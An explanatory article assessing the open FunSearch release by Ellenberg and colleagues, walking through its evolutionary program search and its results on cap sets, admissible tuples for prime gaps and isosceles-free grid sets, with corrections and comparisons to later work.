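# FunSearch as a tool for working mathematicians: the 2025 assessment by Ellenberg and colleagues

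## What FunSearch does and what the authors built

FunSearch is a computer method for finding mathematical objects, such as large graphs or sets of points that obey some rule. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes short programs that build the objects. A fixed procedure scores these programs, and the model bases new ones on those that score well. The name comes from searching for functions written in code (Google DeepMind, 2023).

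In March 2025 Jordan Ellenberg, Cristofero Fraser-Taliente, Thomas Harvey, Karan Srivastava and Andrew Sutherland released an open version of FunSearch, with a paper in which they test it on three problems. They built it for working mathematicians, who should need neither expertise in machine learning nor a computing cluster to use it. To try a new problem, a user edits a small piece of Python and picks a language model from one of many commercial providers.

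Ellenberg was one of twelve authors on the original FunSearch paper in *Nature*, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023). Its results included a 512-point cap set (a set of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three distinct vectors sum to zero modulo 3) larger than any known before. The 2025 paper is therefore partly an insider's assessment, although it reports many scores that fall short of the best known. The work began at a Harvard programme on mathematics and machine learning in autumn 2024. A journal version later appeared in an issue of *Advances in Theoretical and Mathematical Physics* devoted to that programme, dated 2025 but typeset in April 2026. In the preface to the issue, *Mathematics and machine learning program*, Douglas (2025) lists it among the papers on new methods and software, under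 the title "Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery".

Mistral AI, a French maker of language models, gave the authors free credits. Both default models in *Funsearch*, the project's repository under the GitHub account kitft, are also Mistral's. These ties are relevant when considering which models did well.

### Three functions, one of which evolves

The authors explain the set-up with a problem from graph theory. A graph is a collection of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. A 4-cycle is a closed loop through four different vertices. The problem is to find the largest number of edges a graph on n vertices can have if it contains no 4-cycle.

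To put this to FunSearch, the user divides the job among three functions:

- The *evaluate function* scores a finished graph. Here it counts the edges.
- The *solve function* builds the graph. It starts with no edges, goes through all possible edges from the highest priority to the lowest, and adds each one unless it would complete a 4-cycle.
- The *priority function* takes one possible edge and returns a number, which says how early to try it.

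A person writes the first two once and they never change. The language model rewrites only the third.

A graph with five vertices shows why the order matters. If the priority function puts the five edges of a pentagon first, the solve function accepts all five but can't add another, because any diagonal would form a 4-cycle with three of the pentagon's sides. The score is 5. If the priority function instead favours edges that touch vertex 1, the solve function joins vertex 1 to the other four vertices, then adds two edges among those four. The result is two triangles that share a corner, with a score of 6, which is the maximum. Each priority function is a line or two of code, and neither checks for 4-cycles.

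The solve function enforces the rule, so a bad priority function from the language model cannot produce a graph that breaks it. If the priority function runs, the worst outcome is a small graph.

### One turn of the search

Romera-Paredes and colleagues set out the cycle in detail, and the open version follows the same design. At any moment the system holds a stock of programs, split into several separate populations called islands. Every island starts with a copy of the user's first, usually trivial, priority function. One turn then goes like this:

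1. Pick an island at random, each with the same chance.
2. Pick two programs from that island, favouring high scores and short code.
3. Paste both into a prompt, the weaker one under the name `priority_v0` and the stronger one as `priority_v1`. Below them, add the first line of a function called `priority_v2` and leave its body empty.
4. Send the prompt to the language model, which fills in the missing body.
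5. Run the new function inside the solve function and score the result. Throw the program away if it crashes, takes too long or returns something invalid.
6. Store a program that passes, with its score, on the island its parents came from.

To choose programs in step 2, the system groups those with identical scores on every test input into clusters. It first draws a cluster with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the cluster's score and T is a "temperature" that controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. At T = 1, a cluster that scores 22 is about seven times as likely to be drawn as one that scores 20. T falls as an island fills with programs, which makes the draw favour high scores more strongly, and jumps back up after a set number of programs. Within the chosen cluster, shorter programs are more likely to be chosen.

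The system also periodically ranks the islands by their best program and wipes the weaker half. Each wiped island restarts with a copy of the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues did this every four hours. kitft defaults to every ten minutes, with ten islands and a one-hour run. Using separate islands keeps the whole search from settling on one mediocre idea, and the resets replace populations that are stuck while giving more time to those still improving.

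This loop does not train the language model. The model receives only two programs, whose version numbers imply that the second improves on the first, and a blank for a third. It does not receive the programs' numerical scores.

In the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the original team removed FunSearch's components one at a time and gave each reduced version the same task, building a particular collection of 3,003 vectors that helps in constructing large cap sets. The full method completed the collection in two of five runs, and the version with one example program in the prompt instead of two completed it in one of five. Five runs are too few to distinguish those results. The method never succeeded with a single island, when the model saw only the starting program every time, or when the evolving program had to output the whole ordered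 list of vectors instead of a priority for each. Average scores were much lower in the last two cases, which removed evolution and the fixed skeleton of code respectively. The team also replaced the language model with random edits to the code, and no such run came within 240 vectors of the target, even after more than 50 million programs.

### Why the answers must be easy to score

FunSearch relies on solutions being much easier to check than to find. There are about 10^57 ways to draw edges among 20 labelled vertices, too many to search through, but a computer can check one graph for 4-cycles and count its edges in a tiny fraction of a second. The method can therefore work even when nearly all of the language model's suggestions are wrong. The original experiments drew on the order of a million samples from a fast and fairly weak model and used the scorer to pick out the good ones.

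Romera-Paredes and colleagues name two conditions a problem should meet besides being quick to check. The score should measure how good an attempt is, not only whether it passes, and the user should be able to write a skeleton that isolates the part to evolve. Extremal combinatorics, the study of how large or small a structure can be under some restriction, fits well because the size of the structure is a natural score. Searching for the proof of a theorem is a poor fit because it is unclear how to score a proof that does not work yet.

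FunSearch's results are also limited to examples, which give lower bounds on a maximum. If it finds a graph with many edges and no 4-cycle, anyone can check the graph without trusting the search. But a search that stalls at some size doesn't prove that nothing larger exists, so the matching upper bounds have to come from elsewhere.

One advantage of evolving programs, instead of searching for the objects directly, is that a program can be much shorter than the object it generates. In the original work, a few lines of code generated a set of more than 200,000 vectors. Another advantage is that people can read a program and see patterns that would be hard to find in a list of vectors. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that one evolved priority function treated certain groups of coordinates alike, guessed that the set it built had a matching symmetry, and confirmed it. They then restricted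 the search to symmetric sets, which let them reach much larger cases.

### Writing a problem down

In the open version, a single Python file, called the specification, defines each problem. The authors give a complete example for a toy task, evolving a function that recognises prime numbers.

The file begins with instructions for the language model to improve on the earlier versions, make only small changes and keep the code short. The imports and the three functions follow. The evaluate function has a marker above it that reads "run this", and the priority function has one that reads "evolve this". The solve function uses trial division to check whether each number from 5 to n − 1 is prime, and adds a point whenever the priority function gives the same answer. The evaluate function returns that total. The starting version of the priority function returns "true" for every number.

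This scoring rewards partial success, so the search can improve in steps. With n = 100 there are 95 numbers to classify, of which 23 are prime. The starting function scores 23, one that always answers "false" scores 72, one that rejects multiples of 2 and 3 scores 86, and a correct test scores 95.

The language model's prompt contains the file's opening text, the imports and the earlier versions of the evolving function, but leaves out most of the file, including both solve and evaluate. In the printed example, the opening text is only "Finds sets", and the function is described as returning 1 to add a number to the set. Unless the user mentions primes in the separate system prompt (the general instructions that go to the model first), the model's input doesn't specify what the set is.

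FunSearch solves the task of recognizing primes almost at once. When the authors changed the question to "is this number five less than a prime?", the search had much more trouble, although a correct program needs only one extra addition.

The scoring can hardly explain the difference, because the second task gives the same scores over the same 95 numbers. The correct answer is "true" for 23 of them, always answering "false" scores 72, and ruling out the cases where the number plus five is divisible by 2 or 3 scores 86. But a language model is more likely to write a primality test unprompted than a test for being five less than a prime, because primality tests are much more common in the code such models learn from. Romera-Paredes and colleagues took a similar view of the model's part in the original system. They thought it made little use of the problem's context and served mainly as a source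 of varied, valid programs with an occasional good idea. Two toy tasks are thin evidence, but they suggest that FunSearch will solve a problem more easily when the answer resembles code that people often write, and that a user who knows something about the answer should put it in the prompt.

### What the open version adds

Mathematicians could not simply run the FunSearch code that DeepMind published in 2023. It included the evolutionary algorithm, but no language model, no sandbox (a closed-off environment for running untrusted code) and no system for distributing work across many computers. The original experiments were also too large for most departments to run. According to the team's supplement, one experiment of two million programs used 15 high-end graphics processors and five servers for two days, or roughly $800 to $1,400 of rented computing.

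*FunSearch*, a repository by the GitHub user jonppe, filled the first gaps with a version that called an OpenAI model and ran the results. It worked on one program at a time, and jonppe described it as somewhat slow for hard tasks. The 2025 authors built on that code. Their main additions are these:

- **Any kind of function.** The evolving program need not return a priority. It can be a yes-or-no membership test, as in the prime example, or a whole algorithm for multiplying matrices.
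- **Many models.** The user can call Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others directly, or reach them through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models. One run can mix several models, each with its own setting for randomness.
- **Parallel work.** The program sends out many requests at once and scores the replies on all but one of the computer's processor cores.
- **Monitoring.** Scores for each island go live to Weights & Biases, a website for tracking experiments, so that a user can see a search stall and stop it.
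- **Recovery.** The system saves its stock of programs after every 500, and a later run can pick up from there.

To run FunSearch, the user installs Docker (software that runs programs in an isolated container), obtains an access key from a model provider, writes the specification and types one command. As the authors promise, this requires no machine learning expertise, but the user must be comfortable with Python and a command line.

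Using FunSearch also means running code that no person has read, on one's own machine, thousands of times. The open version checks each program first. By default, the evolved code may import only a handful of standard mathematical and utility libraries, and the checker rejects functions that open files or execute further code. The program then runs in one of two sandboxes. The faster one isolates each program in its own process. kitft warns that it is "not fully 'safe'" and that "there are many ways around the security implemented here", though the developers judged it sufficient for their own purposes. The other sandbox uses a separate container and is more secure, but it cannot run programs in parallel, so it loses much of the speed that the new version was meant to provide. The documentation lists each of the two as the default in different places, so it is worth setting the option by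 hand.

The recommended installation runs the whole system inside a Docker container, which limits the damage a stray program can do to the host computer. But the instructions also load the user's access keys into that container, so a program that got past the checks might still reach the keys.

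## Cap sets and admissible tuples, where the search fell short of known records

In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) tried seven language models on cap sets and narrow admissible tuples, running each model eight times on each problem. Each run had a budget of two million relative tokens, a unit that weights input and output text by price, and cost between 50 cents and $20. No run matched the well-established record for either problem.

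### Cap sets in dimension 8

In two dimensions there are nine vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2. The four vectors (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set, because no three of them sum to zero modulo 3. Adding (2,2) would break this rule, since (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), and both entries are multiples of 3. Each of the other four vectors would also complete a triple that sums to zero. No cap set in two dimensions has more than four members.

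The solve function works as in the graph example, but it uses vectors instead of edges and skips any vector that would complete a forbidden triple. In dimension 8, there are 6,561 vectors to order.

A priority function that scores all vectors equally still produces a cap set of 2^8 = 256 vectors if the solve function breaks ties in dictionary order. The solve function then accepts exactly the vectors that contain no 2, because any vector with a 2 completes a triple with two earlier vectors, one with each 2 changed to 0 and the other with each 2 changed to 1.

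Mathematicians know the exact maximum size of a cap set only up to dimension 6, where it is 112. In dimension 8, the largest known cap set had 496 vectors until the original FunSearch found one with 512. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report in their supplement that only 4 of 140 experiments reached 512. Each experiment used about a million samples, so one success took tens of millions of samples on average.

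The best score in 2025 was 448, which three of the 56 runs reached. The seven models' averages lay between 348 and 390.

A cap set of 448 vectors in dimension 8 can be built without a search. Joining every vector of a 112-vector cap set in dimension 6 to every vector of a 4-vector cap set in dimension 2 gives 112 × 4 = 448 vectors of length 8. If three of these vectors sum to zero, their first six entries also sum to zero, which can happen within a cap set only if all three agree in those entries. The last two entries must agree for the same reason, so the three vectors are identical. The 448 vectors therefore form a cap set. Doubling the largest known cap set in dimension 7, which has 236 vectors, gives a larger one of 472. Ellenberg and colleagues do not print the programs that scored 448, so it is unclear whether those programs used the product construction or reached the same size another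 way.

This is weak evidence that the open version searches worse than the original. Each call to the model, which takes in two programs and returns one, uses at least a few hundred tokens, so the budget covered several thousand calls at most, compared with about a million samples in 2023. Even with 56 full-sized experiments at the original success rate of 1 in 35, there would be about a one in five chance that none found a cap set of size 512.

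Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025) later developed *X-evolve*, in which the language model marks parts of its program as adjustable and lists alternatives for each. An ordinary search then tries combinations of these alternatives, so one call to the model supplies a whole family of programs. The team matched the best known cap sets in every dimension from 3 to 8, and reports needing up to a hundred times fewer calls than earlier leading methods.

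### Models that may have seen the answer

The program that builds the 512-vector cap set has been public since December 2023. Ellenberg and colleagues warn that any model trained after that date may have it in its training data. Such a model could score well by recalling the program instead of discovering it. They expect the same problem in mathematical tests of language models in general.

In their own runs, no model used a recalled copy of the whole program, because the score would have jumped to 512. Partial recall is harder to rule out. A model might remember that the record program compares entries at mirrored positions in the vector, which would help it without producing the record. If contamination affected the scores at all, it probably raised them, so they may overstate how well the method would do on a problem with no published answer.

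The success of *X-evolve* calls for more caution, because Zhai and colleagues used models released well after the 512 program and their prompt suggested looking at relationships between an entry, its mirror image and its neighbours. They found that this hint greatly helped the search to converge. The hint was reasonable, since a mathematician who suspects a symmetry should mention it, but it makes the result a poor test of whether a model can find the structure unaided.

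### How a narrow tuple bounds the gap between primes

The second problem comes from number theory. An admissible tuple is an increasing list of integers that, for every prime p, misses at least one remainder modulo p. The list (0, 2, 6) is admissible. All three numbers are even, so they miss the remainder 1 modulo 2. Modulo 3 they leave remainders 0, 2 and 0, so they miss 1. Three numbers cannot cover all the remainders modulo 5 or any larger prime.

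The list (0, 2, 4) is not admissible, because its remainders modulo 3 are 0, 2 and 1. One of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is therefore always a multiple of 3, and all three are prime only for 3, 5, 7. The list (0, 2, 6) is admissible. It gives 5, 7, 11, then 11, 13, 17, then 17, 19, 23, and mathematicians conjecture that it gives infinitely many prime triples.

Nobody can prove that, but mathematicians have proved the weaker result that, for certain values of k, every admissible tuple with k members can be shifted in infinitely many ways so that at least two members become prime. Those two primes differ by at most the tuple's diameter, the difference between its largest and smallest members. The result therefore bounds a prime gap that occurs infinitely often, and a narrower tuple gives a better bound.

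A bound on prime gaps thus needs a small k, which comes from analytic number theory, and a narrow tuple with k members, which comes from combinatorial search. Yitang Zhang's 2013 breakthrough used k = 3,500,000 and gave a bound of 70 million. The Polymath project, an open online collaboration, then looked for narrower tuples. Sutherland (2015), in *Sieve theory and gaps between primes*, gives 55,233,504 as the best known diameter for Zhang's k, which lowers the bound by about a fifth without changing his theorem. Andrew Sutherland, who presented that work on the project's behalf, also co-wrote the 2025 paper with four others.

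Polymath later reached k = 50. The 2025 paper gives the least diameter of a 50-member tuple as 242, and so a prime gap of at most 242, but the correct figure is 246. Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, gives 246 for 50 members and 240 for 49, so 242 is not the least diameter for any number of members. The error does not affect the experiments, which used much longer tuples.

### A deliberately hard start

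For the benchmark, Ellenberg and colleagues fixed the width and tried to fit in as many members as possible. The solve function starts with all the integers from 0 to n. For each prime p up to n, it calls the priority function to get a remainder, then removes every integer that leaves that remainder when divided by p. The remaining integers therefore form an admissible tuple, and their number is the score.

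The starting priority function returns 1 for every prime. With n = 10, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7. The prime 2 removes 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The prime 3 then removes 4 and 10, the prime 5 removes 6, and the prime 7 removes 8. Only 0 and 2 are left.

The result is the same for larger n. An integer m is removed if some prime up to n divides m − 1. Every prime divides 0, so 1 is removed. If m is 3 or more, then m − 1 lies between 2 and n and has a prime factor in that range, so m is also removed. Only 0 and 2 remain, because m − 1 is then −1 or 1, and neither has a prime factor.

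Ellenberg and colleagues write that every constant function leaves at most two numbers. This is true for constants from 0 to n, but it can fail for negative ones. Suppose n = 5,000, the size they tested, and the function always returns −5,000. Then m is removed if a prime up to 5,000 divides m + 5,000, which lies between 5,000 and 10,000. If m + 5,000 is composite, it has a prime factor of at most 100, so m is removed. If it is prime, m remains. There are 560 primes in that range, so this one-line function scores 560.

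The best score in the benchmark was 582, and the best known is 672. Many runs seem to have ended close to the one-line answer. Three of the seven models had a best score of 560 or 561, and all eight runs with Claude 3.5 Haiku finished between 560 and 564. Only two models went clearly higher, with bests of 575 and 582. Returning −5,009 instead of −5,000 gives 561, so small changes to the same idea could account for some of the spread, though this is a guess without the evolved programs.

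One row of the published results also contains an error. It gives DeepSeek's eight runs a lowest score of 421, a highest of 561 and an average of 558. Even if the other seven runs had all scored 561, the average would be below 544.

### What classical sieves achieve at the same width

Taking consecutive primes beats 582 without any search. The 625 primes from 631 to 5,623 span 4,992, and they form an admissible tuple because each is larger than 625, the number of members. A prime p below 631 divides none of them, so they miss the remainder 0 modulo p. A prime p of 631 or more has more possible remainders than the tuple has members, so they miss at least one.

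Other sieves do better. Sutherland compared several on tuples with 632 members, the size that gave Polymath's 2013 bound of 4,680. The table's counts and widths for the classical sieves come from that comparison, except those for the tuple of 625 primes.

| Construction | Members | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Starting priority function | 2 | 2 |
| Constant function returning −5,000 | 560 | 4,970 |
| Best evolved priority function | 582 | at most 5,000 |
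| Primes from 631 to 5,623 | 625 | 4,992 |
| Sieve of Eratosthenes, stopped early | 632 | 4,860 |
| Shifted hybrid sieve | 632 | 4,710 |
| Best known 632-member tuple | 632 | 4,680 |
| Best known at the benchmark's width | 672 | at most 5,000 |

The hybrid sieve removes the odd numbers and the multiples of each small odd prime. For each larger prime, it finds the remainder that the fewest surviving integers share and removes those integers. It repeats this from many starting points and keeps the narrowest result, which is usually within one percent of the best known. To close that gap, the Polymath team used a genetic algorithm, which combines and varies good solutions. It made a variant of a good tuple by changing some of the removals for large primes, merged the two tuples and sieved the union again. Evolutionary search had therefore already produced record tuples a decade earlier, but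 it evolved the tuples themselves rather than programs.

FunSearch had two handicaps here that the hybrid sieve does not. First, the priority function receives only p and n, not the list of surviving integers, so it could find the least common remainder among them only by rebuilding the sieve itself. Second, the solve function performs a removal for every prime up to 5,000, even when the tuple is already admissible.

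The second rule removes most of the tuple of 625 primes. A function that always returns −631 correctly removes all the composite numbers between 631 and 5,631. But it then removes "multiples of p" for each of the 555 primes from 631 to 5,000, which deletes p itself each time, so only 70 members survive. To keep all 625, the function would have to return an unused remainder for each of those 555 primes. Sutherland's sieves stop once the tuple is admissible. If the solve function did the same, the constant −631 would score at least 625.

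Ellenberg and colleagues deliberately chose the hard start. The starting function scores 2, which gives programs that vary their answer with p a strong advantage, and the team considered this a good test of whether FunSearch can evolve anything. They acknowledged that it might make records harder to reach. The benchmark is a less demanding test of evolution than it looks, because a single negative constant takes the score from 2 to 560. A bad result on it is also weak evidence of how FunSearch would do with a solve function built to find narrow tuples.

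Ellenberg and colleagues describe one alternative, modelled on the cap-set version. The priority function would rank the integers from 0 to n, and the solve function would add them in that order, skipping any that broke admissibility. A constant priority function then does well from the start. The solve function goes through the integers in order and accepts 0, 2, 6, 8 and 12, and at each step the tuple is as narrow as possible for its size. It next accepts 18, which gives a diameter of 18, but the narrowest six-member tuple has diameter 16. They give no benchmark scores for this version.

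### Where a narrower tuple would still help

The bound on gaps between consecutive primes stood at 246 from 2014 until August 2026. MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* (2026) lists new bounds of 240, 236, 212 and 186, all dated between 30 August and 3 September. Each came from proving the theorem about shifted tuples for a smaller k, for which the narrowest tuple was already available, rather than from finding a narrower tuple.

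The proofs give each number n a weight, chosen to favour values for which the tuple shifted by n is likely to contain primes. They compare the sum of the weights over a long range of n with the same sum after each weight is multiplied by the number of primes in that shifted tuple. If the second sum is larger, some shifted tuple must contain at least two primes. This is easier to prove for tuples with more members, so the difficulty is proving it for a tuple with few.

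Stadlmann proved the theorem for tuples with 49 members, which gives a bound of 240. The weights are built from divisors of the shifted numbers, and she enlarged the range of usable divisors by combining an older theorem on how evenly primes are distributed with newer estimates. In OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes*, GPT-6 Astra enlarged the range further by imposing conditions on how the divisors factor. It proved the theorem for tuples with 40 members, which gives a bound of 186, the diameter of the narrowest admissible tuple of that size. The same model, prompted by the mathematician Romyar Sharifi, produced a manuscript with an even smaller bound, *Prime gaps at most 182* (Sharifi, 2026).

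Searching for narrower tuples cannot improve the results for pairs of primes, because those results use values of k far below 342, and the least diameter is already known for every k up to 342. A narrower tuple could help only with groups of three or more primes, which need a larger k.

The 2025 paper used prime triples as its example. The best k for triples was 35,265, from Stadlmann's *On primes in arithmetic progressions and bounded gaps between many primes* (2023), and the narrowest known admissible tuple of that size had diameter 396,504. Ellenberg and colleagues thought a narrower tuple almost certainly existed, and finding one would have improved the bound.

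That target is now out of date, and improving the old 35,265-member tuple would no longer affect the record for triples. Roeling (2026), in *NeuralCert*, proved the theorem for triples with k = 3,655 and took a tuple of diameter 33,118 from the public database that Polymath set up. A month later Lewulis (2026), in *Clusters of primes revisited*, lowered k to 3,438 and the bound to 31,140. Lewulis also cited a newer preprint by Annanay Kapila with a bound of 20,370.

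The new values of k suit a computer search better because they are about a tenth of the old one and fall within the database, which covers tuples of up to 5,000 members. The entries for tuples of more than 342 members are the narrowest anyone has found, but in general nobody has proved that they are the narrowest possible. Lewulis built the 3,438-member tuple with a shifted greedy sieve and is sure that deeper calculation would yield a narrower one.

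## Grid points with no isosceles triangle, where the formulation decided the result

The third test problem is to find the largest number of points one can choose from an n × n grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Flat triangles count too, so no chosen point may lie halfway between two others. The four corners of a 1 × 2 rectangle are allowed, because any three of them form a triangle with three different side lengths, but the four corners of a square are not.

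Ellenberg and colleagues also benchmarked their seven language models on this problem, but they used it mainly to find out how much the result depends on how a mathematician formulates the question for FunSearch.

SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a list of logical constraints can all hold at once, give the exact maximum up to about n = 32, where it is 56. Nobody knows how fast the maximum grows for larger n. Jánosik, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding configurations of small size in the square grid*, trace the question to Wu, to Ellenberg and Jain, and to Erdős, and report the conjecture that the maximum grows in proportion to n. The exact values fit this conjecture well. Charton, Ellenberg and colleagues (2024), in *PatternBoost*, estimate the maximum at about 16n/9.

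They can prove a slightly weaker result. The grid contains at most about n⁴ log n isosceles triangles. Suppose we keep each of the n² points with probability p and then delete a point from every triangle that survives. Each triangle survives with probability p³, so if p is a small multiple of 1/(n√log n), there are more points than triangles, and about n/√log n points remain. In *Sparse coloring for isosceles-free grids*, Song (2026) used help from the coding agent Codex to improve this bound by a factor of about √(log log n), which grows extremely slowly. The proof uses a colouring of the grid in which no isosceles triangle has all three corners in one colour. The points of the most common colour form a no-isosceles set, so a colouring with few colours guarantees a large set, although the proof doesn't show which points to pick.

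The 2025 paper gives an upper bound of n^(2−ε), which is stronger than its argument supports. The argument is that no column may contain three equally spaced points, but for any fixed ε, a column can meet that condition and still hold more than n^(1−ε) points once n is large enough. A few months earlier, Charton and colleagues, including Ellenberg, had written that even a bound of n^1.99 was an open problem. A newer bound by Croot and colleagues, which Song cites, still has an exponent that approaches 2 as n grows.

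### Evolving on one grid and testing on another

The basic setup is the same as for cap sets, with grid points instead of vectors and isosceles triangles instead of forbidden triples. Because the priority function takes n as an input, a program evolved on a 9 × 9 grid runs unchanged on a 32 × 32 grid. Ellenberg and colleagues see this as a basic difference from more traditional machine learning.

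Ellenberg and colleagues evolved priority functions on single grid sizes, on ranges of sizes, and on sizes drawn at random between 8 and 50. When a search used several sizes, they divided each set's size by the grid size n so that large grids would not dominate the score. Each search ran for 30 minutes with a small Mistral model. They also ran the solve function with random priorities to measure what the greedy procedure achieves without evolution.

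Every evolved function beat random priorities, even on grids much larger than those it had evolved on. One function that evolved on the 9 × 9 grid produced 46 points on the 32 × 32 grid, as many as the best basic functions that evolved on the 32 × 32 grid itself.

Training on several grid sizes did not help the functions generalise better, which is odd because one would expect it to favour tactics that work at every size. The comparison may be a little unfair, though, since the team reported only the best of the functions evolved on single sizes.

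### Why the functions chose the edge

The evolved functions nearly always gave high priorities to points near the edge of the grid, whatever grid sizes they had evolved on. Ellenberg and colleagues say every machine learning method they have tried on this problem produces sets concentrated near the boundary. They say they had not thought of favouring these points until they saw the output, although the idea seemed obvious afterwards.

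A triangle is isosceles when two points are equally far from a third. When points are far apart, their squared distances can take many different values, so two are less likely to be equal. In a 5 × 5 grid, the other 24 points lie at only five different distances from the centre, so the centre is the apex of 52 isosceles triangles. From a corner, the other 24 points lie at 14 different distances, so the corner is the apex of only 10. Choosing a point near the edge therefore rules out fewer later choices.

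The team then coded this idea by hand as a priority function that returns a point's distance from the centre. It beat random priorities and did almost as well as the function evolved at n = 9. They take the small gap as a sign that the evolved function contains some other tactic that works across sizes.

A simpler possibility is that the evolved function just has a better definition of "near the edge". Distance from the centre is a crude measure of closeness to the edge because it favours corners. On a 32 × 32 grid, the middle of an edge is about 15.5 units from the centre, while a point four rows and four columns in from a corner is 16.3 units away and so gets a higher priority. Comparing the evolved function with a rule based on distance to the nearest edge would help to test this explanation, but Ellenberg and colleagues report no such comparison.

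The team tested for other tactics by removing the edge. They used a torus, where the left side of the grid joins the right and the top joins the bottom. The advantage over random priorities shrank a lot but did not vanish. Something in the function evolved at n = 9 still helped on much larger grids, and the team say they are not sure what it is. Unlike on the ordinary grid, training on varied sizes helped, and the function that generalised best had evolved on random sizes.

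The only clue they give is that the torus function's high priorities cluster in the middle of the picture. The clustering may matter, though its position doesn't, because a torus has no middle. If distances are measured the shorter way round, points in a block half the torus's width are never closer across the join, so the block behaves like an ordinary grid of half the size. The best set on a 16 × 16 grid has 28 points and would remain valid on a 32 × 32 torus, where the team's example has 30. The function may have found only this kind of packing, but that is a guess without its code.

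### Adding, removing and choosing points

The solve function can also start from the full grid and remove points in order of priority until no isosceles triangle is left. On the 32 × 32 grid, a function evolved this way at n = 16 left 8 points. Many of the removed points could have gone back in without forming an isosceles triangle. On average, removing points at random did better than the evolved functions.

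Ellenberg and colleagues call adding and removing mathematically equivalent, and present the gap between 46 and 8 as evidence that equivalent formulations can perform very differently. The two do have the same best possible score, since one can put the points of a largest set at the top of the list for adding or at the bottom for removing. But when the list is imperfect, the solve function for adding skips any point that would form an isosceles triangle with points it has already kept, so its 46 points can come from anywhere in the list. When removing, it keeps only the points at the end, so it can reach 46 only if the last 46 points contain no isosceles triangle.

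FunSearch is forgiving because its solve function corrects the priority function's mistakes, and the removing version therefore loses that correction. The team's removing version for graphs without 4-cycles skips any edge that is not in a 4-cycle, but the grid version, as they describe it, has no such rule. The score of 8 is good evidence that the solve function matters, but it does little to show that removing points is a bad idea in itself.

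In the basic setup, the priority function ranks every point before the first one is placed, which they consider strange. They compare it to a chess engine that ranks all possible moves before the game and then always plays the highest-ranked legal one. Such an engine would play very badly. In another experiment, they therefore let the evolving function use the points already chosen to propose the next one. The solve function added that point unless it would complete an isosceles triangle.

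The example the team gives reached 39 points on the 32 × 32 grid. Results varied more than in the basic setup and were still worse overall, which they found counter-intuitive. One would expect a function that can react to the current position to do at least as well as one that cannot.

But the experiment gave the function information about the current set and, at the same time, made it find legal points, which the solve function had done before. The function could repeat a point or suggest one outside the grid, so the team had to limit the number of suggestions. They began with a limit of 3n, or 96 at n = 32, and got better results after raising it to the order of n². In the basic setup, the solve function tries all 1,024 points, so it always ends with a set that cannot be extended, whereas the new version can run out of suggestions while usable points remain.

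A fairer test of the chess analogy would keep the old division of labour and have the priority function score every remaining point based on the current set. Ellenberg and colleagues mention this design for graphs but give no results for it on the grid. It would take more computing time because the scores would have to be recalculated after every move.

### Symmetry

The most successful change was to require symmetric sets. The solve function then adds a point with all its mirror images, or skips the whole group if any of them would create an isosceles triangle. The team tried reflection in the horizontal and vertical centre lines, in one diagonal, and in both diagonals.

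Imposing symmetry makes the search much smaller. With horizontal and vertical reflection, the 1,024 points of a 32 × 32 grid fall into 256 groups of four, and a set of 52 points takes only 13 successful choices. However, a point on a mirror line is equally far from both points of any mirrored pair, so a set containing such a pair can have no points on the line. On a grid of even width, the horizontal and vertical mirror lines pass between grid points and exclude none of them, but a diagonal mirror line excludes the whole diagonal.

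The scores below are for functions tested at the grid size they evolved on. They come from Ellenberg and colleagues, except for the best known value at n = 64, which has since risen from 110 to 112.

| Grid size n | 12 | 13 | 16 | 21 | 23 | 25 | 27 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best known | 20 | 22 | 28 | 36 | 40 | 44 | 48 | 56 | 112 |
| Basic setup | 20 | 20 | 26 | 34 | 36 | 40 | 40 | 46 | 86 |
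| Symmetric setup | 20 | 22 | 28 | 36 | 40 | 40 | 44 | 52 | 96 |

The symmetric setup matched the best known value at five sizes, four of which the basic setup had missed. It fell short from n = 25 on. The basic setup can also reach 96 at n = 64, but only one of the 56 benchmark runs did so.

Symmetry helped less on grid sizes the functions had not evolved on. It improved generalisation for every kind of training, but only to about the level of the best basic function, which evolved on the 9 × 9 grid. This makes sense if symmetry mainly makes a given grid easier to search, because the boundary tactic was already available without it.

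### Small sets that cannot grow

Changing one line of the evaluate function so that it returns minus the size of the set makes FunSearch look for small no-isosceles sets instead of large ones. No further point can be added to these sets, because the solve function tries every point before it stops. The team's example has 28 points on a 41 × 41 grid.

Ellenberg and colleagues know of no earlier work on sets of grid points with no isosceles triangle, and they suspect that a person could improve their sets without much difficulty. The corresponding question for sets with no three points in a line is much older. FunSearch's contribution here was to make it easy to get some first examples for a new problem.

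A function evolved at n = 16 did much better on grids of even width than on those of odd width, so testing it only at 20, 30, 40 and 50 would have made it seem to generalise better than it did. Ellenberg and colleagues advise against choosing test sizes that all lie in an arithmetic progression.

### What other methods reached at n = 64

FunSearch's best score of 96 was well below the 110 that PatternBoost had already reached. PatternBoost alternates between a simple search and a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The search produces many valid sets, and the transformer trains on the best of them and generates similar ones. These usually contain errors, so the search repairs them, adds points where it can, and passes the best results back to the transformer for another round.

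Before using PatternBoost on this grid, Charton and colleagues spent about three months running searches designed for the problem, which produced around a million sets of 104 to 108 points. PatternBoost's transformer trained on this collection, and within a few days the method had found a set of 110. FunSearch had no such collection to start from and a much smaller computing budget, so comparing the two methods' records doesn't show which would do better with equal resources.

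A conventional search with no symmetry imposed did no better than FunSearch. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware MCTS for Extremal Problems in Combinatorial Geometry*, used tree search, which tries sequences of moves and spends more time on the promising ones. With up to a week on a single processor core, they found sets of about 1.4n points, or roughly 90 at n = 64.

Charton and colleagues suspected that 112 points were possible at n = 64, because the maximum doubles from 28 at n = 16 to 56 at n = 32. They tried for months but never found such a set. In November 2025, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues reported in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* that they had found one with Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve.

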